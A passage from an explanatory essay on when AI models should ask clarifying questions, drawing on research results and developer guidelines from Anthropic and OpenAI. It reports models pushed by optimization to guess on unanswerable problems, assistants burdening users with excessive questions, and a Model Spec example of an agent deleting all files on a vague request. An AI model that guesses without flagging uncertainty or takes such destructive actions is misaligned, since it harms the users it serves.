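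One set contained school math problems that each lacked a necessary condition. GPT-4.1-mini got 1.1 percent of them right, versus about 96 percent of the complete versions. The two optimizers raised its score on the incomplete problems to 4.2 and 1.2 percent. Before optimization, the model sensibly declined to answer 94.6 percent of the time. Afterwards it declined 49.3 percent of the time with the first optimizer and 15.8 percent with the second, so optimization mostly made it guess. Guessing helped somewhat on another set of math questions, where scores rose from 24.8 percent to at most 45.5 percent, less than half the score on the complete questions.

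Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling predicts this. The optimizers learned about the type of task but received no new information about the particular request, so they could only improve the model's guesses.

Knowing the type of task is more useful for deciding what to ask. Richter and colleagues had a model study solved tasks and write a checklist of what each type of request needs to specify. The programming checklist includes whether a function must preserve the order of its input, which many users wouldn't think to mention. With the checklist in its instructions, the model asked about the missing details, and after ten turns its success rate had risen by about 33 percentage points on programming tasks and 14 on math problems. The study involved no real users, who might not have known all the answers.

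### Why assistants ask so little

Herlihy and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences between two replies discourages questions, because the people comparing them don't see what happens next. In the first restaurant example, a guess is worth 8 on average as soon as the assistant replies. At that point, a question has only lost the user 1, and its advantage appears one turn later. An annotator who sees only the first turn will therefore tend to prefer the guess.

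One experiment with GPT-4 and simulated users who wanted movie recommendations compared asking a question first with recommending immediately. When GPT-4 asked first, the user had no recommendations after the first turn. But the recommendations in the second turn met more of the user's requirements than those GPT-4 made immediately, especially when the request had stated at most one requirement.

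Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found the same bias in a widely used collection of training data. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. They trained a model on this data and had it play the supporter in emotional support conversations. With more preference training, the model became less likely to ask questions and give acknowledgments at the points where human supporters had done so.

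The evidence about clarifying questions is weaker. They made up 3 percent of the human supporters' messages. The model's share was 0.5 percent before preference training and 0.9 percent after it, and the difference between those two figures is within the margin of error. In a second family of models, preference training made questions and acknowledgments 7 to 12 percent rarer on average. Preference training probably contributes to the problem, but the first model hardly ever asked for clarification even before it.

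Newer models still tend to answer directly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) reports that models typically answered more than 95 percent of questions and rarely asked for clarification, even when the question was ambiguous. Claude models asked the most. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still described clarifying behavior as scarce in practice.

GPT-5.2, however, asked something in 97 percent of its attempts at the long tool-use tasks. The setting seems to matter a great deal. A quiz question is meant to be answered, while the agents in those tasks had a tool solely for asking the user questions. But having the tool doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 3 Flash had the same one in the software tasks and never used it.

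Just telling a model to ask more questions is a crude remedy. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to do this, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent of its messages, compared with 28 percent for people. The timing of its questions still matched people's poorly.

### When a question isn't worth asking

In the worked example, each question subtracted 1 from a result worth 10. If a request leaves ten details open and the assistant asks about each, the questions cancel out the full value of the dinner. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking during a long task: interrupting the user, waiting for a reply, and losing the user's trust by asking too much. They also used a model to review the agents' questions, and it rated 38 percent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything as having more questions than necessary.

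Needless questions can leave the user worse off without improving the answer. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares a system that asks questions with one that always answers immediately. The system that asked was right 78.2 percent of the time and scored 0.486 after a penalty for its questions, while the other was right 79.2 percent of the time and scored 0.584. Most of the questions were offers, such as adding an item to the cart, and only a few were about what the user meant.

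Users may also lose patience. When the simulated users in the image study could stop answering at any time, the trained assistant recovered 69.1 percent of the hidden details instead of 78.2 percent. A version trained with impatient users did slightly worse with them, at 65.9 percent, even though that training should have taught it to ask the most valuable questions first. The real participants typically answered three questions per round.

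Some users can't answer. Suppose there is only an even chance that the user knows whether "Friday" means this week, perhaps because a colleague passed on the request. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 8, which is no better than guessing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore trained a small model for software tasks to ask only for information that affects the result and that users can realistically provide. The model matched GPT-5 with 41 percent fewer questions. Questions were easier for users to answer when they were specific, narrow and based on evidence from the task.

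The same advice applies to preferences the user hasn't formed yet. "How much is a terrace worth to you?" is hard to answer, but "The terrace costs $20 extra. Do you want it?" gives the user a specific choice.

Questions can also draw out more information than the task requires. Shaikh and colleagues warn that an assistant that asks many questions may lead people to disclose sensitive information. An assistant booking dinner needs to know about the guests' dietary restrictions but has no reason to ask about their general health.

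### What developers tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to help train them. It calls for Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally." A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

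They also ask Claude to respect standards that the user might not mention even when explaining their goals, such as not switching to a different programming language. These standards cover much of what users would never think to say. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification when there is "genuine ambiguity".

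OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." Under the spec, the assistant should avoid such mistakes by considering which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and asking questions when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

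The two companies agree that an assistant should normally infer what it can and sometimes ask, but these passages emphasize different factors. Anthropic's concerns how plausible the competing interpretations are, which corresponds to q, the chance of a mistake. OpenAI's concerns how much depends on the choice, which is closer to D, the damage. An assistant needs to consider both, because plausibility alone would lead it to treat an 80 percent guess the same way for a free booking as for a large deposit, and damage alone would lead it to ask for confirmation before every payment, however clear the instruction.

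Neither company gives a threshold for asking, and no single threshold would work for every task. But the phrases "genuine ambiguity" and "as appropriate" leave most of the decision to training, where the preference for immediate answers may prevail.

### Stating the assumption and continuing

The assistant can also write "I'm assuming you mean this Friday" and carry on. The user then has to reply only if the assumption is wrong, and the assistant doesn't have to wait. A guideline in an earlier version of the Model Spec, listed in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, recommends both stating assumptions and asking questions when appropriate.

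Suppose that reading the sentence subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome and correcting the booking subtracts 2. If the user always notices a wrong assumption in time, stating the assumption is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 − 0.2 = 9.4, compared with 9 for asking. If the user sometimes misses a wrong assumption and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0, the user has to catch 75 percent of mistakes for stating the assumption to be as good as asking. If an uncorrected mistake is worth −50, the user has to catch 97 percent of them.

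Stating the assumption is much easier to justify when the alternative is guessing silently. In the case without the deposit, it is the better choice if the user catches more than one mistake in eight. An assistant that has decided not to ask should therefore usually state its assumption, provided the assumption matters and the user hasn't already made it clear.

Users who overestimate how clear their instructions were may well miss a stated assumption, especially if it appears in the middle of a long report rather than at the top. The deep research agents that worked from shortened questions seldom stated their assumptions at all.

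Herlihy and colleagues tested a related strategy of covering several possibilities in one reply. In the movie experiment, these replies met fewer of the user's requirements than direct answers did, because many of the recommendations were for people who wanted something else. Replies with a few clarifying questions were the shortest on average. These results are evidence against listing every possibility, but weaker evidence against stating a single assumption, which adds one sentence and leaves the user with one answer to check.

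The assistant can also act on an assumption in a way that makes a mistake easier to correct. If the restaurant allows free cancellation until Thursday evening, the assistant can reserve a table for this Friday and tell the user immediately. The user can then correct a wrong guess with one short reply, as long as they read the message before the deadline. If the restaurant requires a nonrefundable deposit, the assistant should find out which Friday the user means before paying.
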